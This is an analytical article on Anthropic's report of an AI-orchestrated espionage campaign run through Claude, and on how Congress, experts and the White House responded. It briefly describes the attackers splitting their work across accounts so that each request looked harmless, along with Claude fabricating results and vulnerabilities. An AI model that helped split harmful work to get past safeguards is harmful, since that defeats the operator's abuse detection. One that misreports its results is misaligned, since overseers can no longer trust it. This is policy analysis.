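Anthropic did have a commercial interest in the report's claims. In his written statement to Congress, Graham said that a large fraction of the world's biggest cybersecurity companies had piloted or deployed its models, and he urged that defenders get more of them. A report that Claude can do the work of ten hackers helps Anthropic sell Claude as a defense against hackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected that Anthropic also wanted regulation.

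Anthropic had also overstated a model's abilities at least once before. In 2024 its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, claimed in a post that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. Security researcher Sean Heelan looked at his example and found that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix, according to The Stack. Clinton responded that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

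All of this is reason to read the report carefully, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated, or what it exaggerated. The company is very unlikely to have invented the campaign. It says it notified victims and worked with the authorities, and Graham repeated the account under oath. If there had been no attacks, quite a few people could have said so. Anthropic also made embarrassing admissions in the report, including that spies had used its product to break into government agencies and that the product had often misled the spies about the results.

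Seun Ajao, who lectures in AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that details including the need to correct Claude's hallucinations and the small number of successful break-ins "ring true". But he thought parts of the story were probably overstated.

That seems the most reasonable view. Exaggeration is most likely where only Anthropic has the data and a higher number makes Claude look more capable, as with the 80 to 90 percent figure. Anthropic's one known numerical error, the figure of thousands of requests per second, was of this kind, but one quickly corrected error is not much evidence of a habit.

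### Those who took it seriously

Many experts accepted the report's main message. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* called the campaign the start of a new era for AI agents in cyberattacks. The article made clear that people had monitored and redirected Claude's work, so it did not present the attack as fully automatic. But its description of the campaign came from Anthropic, and it repeated a version of the mistaken speed claim, "thousands of actions per second", the week after the correction. Its other evidence that attackers were gaining ground concerned different problems, such as phishing messages written with AI.

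Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, used the report as the starting point for a talk at the RSA security conference in March 2026. He said the operation had worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). This is a good reply to critics who dismissed the campaign because its tools were ordinary. Joyce has far more experience of state hacking than most of the people arguing about the report, so his judgement of what such an attack means deserves weight, but it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

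The campaign also appears in ATT&CK, a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains and security teams around the world rely on, but the entry is not independent confirmation. Entry C0062 lists 26 techniques that the group used and cites the same source for all of them. Glexia's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, a security company's copy of the entry, shows that its only two references are Anthropic's full report and shorter announcement, both from November 2025. The entry is still a useful index of what Anthropic said, and it is slightly more cautious about the culprit, which it calls "a likely China nexus espionage actor".

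## What did Washington do with the report?

On 13 November, the day Anthropic published the report, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on social media, "Guys wake the f up," according to Common Dreams. He warned that "this" would destroy us sooner than we think unless AI regulation became a national priority "tomorrow".

Yann LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported, meaning that a company or industry bends regulation to its own benefit. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since his employer, Meta, had released many open models.

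The accusation predated the report. On 14 October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Murphy's post wasn't closely tied to the facts of the case either, since he named no rule that would have stopped the campaign.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, complained that although California had passed a law on safety at large AI labs, most of the industry (not Anthropic) was still pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules, with nothing to replace them. By the time of the House hearing in December, President Trump had moved policy away from what Murphy wanted by signing an executive order against state AI rules that his administration considered burdensome.

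### Two letters

On 26 November three Republican chairmen from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify on 17 December. Drawing closely on the report, they wrote that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical workload" and that people stepped in at the main decision points. They also mentioned the fabricated credentials. They were worried that a capable state group could do all this with a commercial American product, even when the company selling it had strong safeguards and responded quickly. They relied on Anthropic's own account of how strong the safeguards were.

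Six days later, two senators wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. They were Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, and Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Hassan (2025) published, has six questions, and they wanted answers by 9 January 2026:

1. When did Anthropic tell his office, or an agency it works with, about the attack?
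2. Which agencies were investigating, and how were they helping Anthropic and the victims?
3. Had the group targeted any US government agencies or contractors, and had it got in?
4. Did he know of other attacks that used an AI agent in this way?
5. How would his office work with AI companies to limit such attacks?
6. How could Congress help?

These were probably the most useful questions anyone in Congress asked about the campaign, because Cairncross could have answered several of them from government records. No public reply is known, but he may have answered privately, particularly if some answers were classified.

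The House hearing did not establish which authorities Anthropic had coordinated with. Nobody asked Graham, who testified in Amodei's place, when Anthropic had told the government or whether any American agency was on the target list. Representative Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma wanted to thank whichever part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, and asked Graham which it was. Graham couldn't name one and offered to follow up, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript. When Representative Dale Strong of Alabama asked how much the department and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could see of such incidents, Graham said he wasn't familiar with that. Graham runs a research team, so someone else at Anthropic may well have handled contacts with the government.

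### What Graham asked for

The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and members spent some time on immigration and the Texas power grid. Graham made three requests.

Graham wanted more government testing of AI models, and asked Congress to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law and expand its work. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests Anthropic's models before release under a voluntary agreement. Graham also supported transparency standards under which the largest developers would publish how they assess and reduce national security risks.

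Testing would probably not have stopped GTG-1002. Anthropic's models were already being tested, and testing what a model can do does not show which customers are lying about who they are. Testing could have helped defenders see that campaigns like this were becoming possible. Graham made roughly this argument: "it's really hard to win if we can't see the playing field".

Graham's request for better channels to share threat intelligence fits the campaign more closely. The operators had spread their work over many accounts so that each piece looked harmless. A group that spread its work over several companies' models would be even harder to catch, because no single company could see the whole pattern. Graham wanted channels between AI labs and the government like those that already exist for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. When Strong asked what the government should do first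 if money was short, Graham chose these channels, along with deciding which infrastructure most needed protection.

Graham also wanted defenders to have AI tools, and asked Congress to remove barriers to using them. Royal Hansen of Google agreed. He compared defenders to the cobbler's children who have no shoes, and said they could use the automation that found weaknesses for GTG-1002 to find and patch them instead. Both men's companies sell such tools, but Hansen's point is sound, because an agent that can find a hole in a stranger's network should find one more easily in a network its owner runs.

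These requests only modestly support LeCun's suspicion. None of them would ban or restrict open models. But Anthropic would have to change little, since it already submits to the testing and publishes much of what a transparency standard would require, while smaller rivals might find that standard a burden if Congress ever extended it to them.

Only Representative Seth Magaziner asked directly what regulation was needed to make sure commercial AI products had adequate guardrails. Hansen answered by citing Google's voluntary security framework, and Magaziner's time ran out.

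### The argument about chips

Graham also called for keeping advanced AI chips out of China. Companies need large numbers of these chips to train a leading model, he argued, and US export controls have limited how many China can get, so its models have fallen behind. The operators of GTG-1002 therefore "had to use our systems", which let Anthropic see them, ban them and alert the government. If China could buy the chips freely, its companies might train models that were just as good at hacking but had none of the safeguards, in which case, he wrote, "we simply won't see the attacks coming".

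The operators' choice of Claude shows that they preferred it, but not that they "had to" use it, since they may have had a second choice that was nearly as good. Graham wrote earlier in the same statement that "many models available today could soon be able to conduct such an attack". If he was right, the advantage he described was already disappearing.

Others at the hearing gave reasons to think so. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former head of security at Twitter, said that American software companies were tempted to build models from the Chinese company DeepSeek into their products because the models performed well. Brecheen said in his opening statement that if American companies shut attackers out, they would find other ways to get the technology.

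Chinese developers also only need to match the Claude model that GTG-1002 used in September 2025, not the best American model, to make such a campaign possible. If they were a year behind then, they would have reached that level by about September 2026.

Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, further weaken Graham's argument. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* relayed the view that these models would eventually be able to run such operations too. Spies who run one on their own computers have no account for Anthropic to ban, and they need far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

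Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A company that succeeds can pick up some of the better model's abilities without matching the computing power behind it. In September 2026 US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of trying to distil American models, CyberScoop reported.

However, chips matter a great deal for training the best models and for how many copies of a model a group can run at once. Chinese-speaking operators were still using Claude in 2026, after the publicity, so they presumably thought it was worth the risk of getting caught. But Anthropic can't tell how typical they are, because it doesn't see attackers who download other models instead.

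The controls have probably given American companies some time in which they can watch some of the attackers. Graham went much further in a written answer after the hearing, calling keeping advanced computing power from authoritarian countries "the single most important structural safeguard we have". One campaign by a group that happened to pick Claude isn't enough evidence for that claim. The policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, several of which publish open models, so LeCun's charge applies best here.

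### The fight over the H200

The argument came up at an awkward moment for the Republicans running the hearing, because Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Representative Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, called the decision "extremely shocking" and accused Trump of trying to please a donor. Magaziner, also a Democrat, asked whether any witness or colleague wanted to defend it.

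Nobody did. Coates said he shared the concern, because American companies can put safeguards on their own models but not on China's. Graham told Thanedar that Chinese labs with similar computing power could train models at least as good at hacking as American ones. Magaziner had called the H200 "next generation", but neither Coates nor Graham mentioned that it was no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip.

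Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chairing the hearing, was more guarded. He said chips called for "a pause moment" to decide what to share and what to hold back, and that the hearing was probably not the place to discuss that. But he and Hansen both said they wanted other countries to rely on American technology. They were talking mainly about allies and developing countries, though people often make the same argument for selling chips to China.

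Magaziner wanted to hold the chips back until the US could verify that China would not use them to attack the US. GTG-1002 is an odd example to support this position because, by Graham's account, Claude ran on American infrastructure throughout, so the sale would not have affected this campaign. It could affect later ones if Graham is right about what China would do with the chips.

### How the story grew

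Magaziner introduced the H200 question by saying China had just launched the first known "AI-powered cyber attack against our country". Ogles later said Anthropic's report showed "an intentional attack to undermine the United States of America". Coates wrote in his prepared statement that the targets were "across the United States", and cited Anthropic's report as his source on the campaign.

Anthropic had not said that the campaign was an attack on the United States. Graham's written statement, which the members had, described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, so Magaziner could be partly right when he spoke of "U.S. organizations". Graham corrected Luttrell about the supposed break-in at Anthropic but did not correct the claims about an attack on the country.

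Spying on foreign governments and companies is serious, but it gives the United States a weaker reason to retaliate or restrict trade than an attack on the United States would. That may be why Hassan and Ernst asked Cairncross whether the group had targeted any American agencies.

The senators made a different mistake, writing that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". Anthropic's full report applied that figure only to the hands-on steps and said that people approved the moves between stages. Brecheen said that attackers could now run complex campaigns with "little to no human interaction". Luttrell thought AI had reduced "hundreds of attackers" to two or three, while Graham estimated a reduction from ten people to one.

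Anthropic is partly to blame for this. It called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and the senators quoted those words. The three House chairmen repeated them too, but they had mentioned the human decision points a paragraph earlier in their letter, so a careful reader would not conclude that Claude had acted alone.

### A law that keeps expiring

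Members of Congress kept returning to one existing law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from legal liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. That covers at least part of what Anthropic did when it passed technical traces to other AI labs.

The Act's original ten-year term ran out on 30 September 2025, probably days after Anthropic finished its ten-day investigation. Congress revived it late that year until 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Anthropic has not said when it shared its traces, so it may have shared some of them while the Act had lapsed. On 3 February Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, and Congress backdated the protection to the original expiry, as *Congress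 Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

At the hearing, Thanedar, who wanted a ten-year renewal, asked all the witnesses how important a long-term renewal was. Coates called it critical and Hansen was very supportive. Graham didn't answer, although the subject was close to his own request.

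Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is blocking a long renewal over an issue that has little to do with AI. He will not allow one without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he told Roll Call he had been offering the amendment for more than two years, so the dispute began well before GTG-1002. The House committee had voted unanimously in 2025 for a renewal to 2035. Hassan, who co-wrote the letter to Cairncross, co-sponsors a ten-year renewal in the Senate.

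On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill, arguing that recent incidents had shown AI exploiting software flaws at machine speed. The House version of the bill contained the renewal, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). As of early December, Congress does not appear to have settled the matter, and the law expires in less than a week.

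A lapse might do less harm than the campaigners suggest. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of short extensions. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing, which could include some AI companies. He also thought the Act could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that Congress should add newer problems such as distillation. A ten-year renewal would keep the legal protection in place but would not create the channels to the government that Graham had asked for.

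### The other requests in 2026

Near the end of the hearing, Ogles said he would like to talk to each witness about a working group outside Congress that would report back to it and include members of both parties. Without such conversations, he said, the promises to share information were "all platitudes". He named no members and set no date. The printed record of the hearing does not mention the group again, even in the witnesses' later written answers.

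The committee sent out its written questions in February 2026. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia asked Graham about quantum computing, and Graham used his answer to repeat his requests, including that Congress should "permanently authorize CAISI". So the centre still had no permanent basis in law when he wrote. His list of three requests now included export controls instead of AI tools for defenders.

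By spring, attention had moved from GTG-1002 to what newer models could do. In April, Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing. Cairncross led the administration's response, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. In May, a group of House members sent him a letter asking for a plan to handle the large number of software flaws that AI was finding and to give trusted defenders more access to the models (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). The access they wanted is close to what Graham had originally requested, but the new models alone were enough reason to ask for it.

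In September, Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference that the US and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. He wanted to keep AI out of the hands of adversaries without slowing innovation too much.

By mid-June the government had already restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over national security concerns, and more than 50 cybersecurity leaders had signed a letter asking it to lift the restrictions, according to Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). Six months earlier, Graham had asked Congress to help get Anthropic's models to people like the signers.
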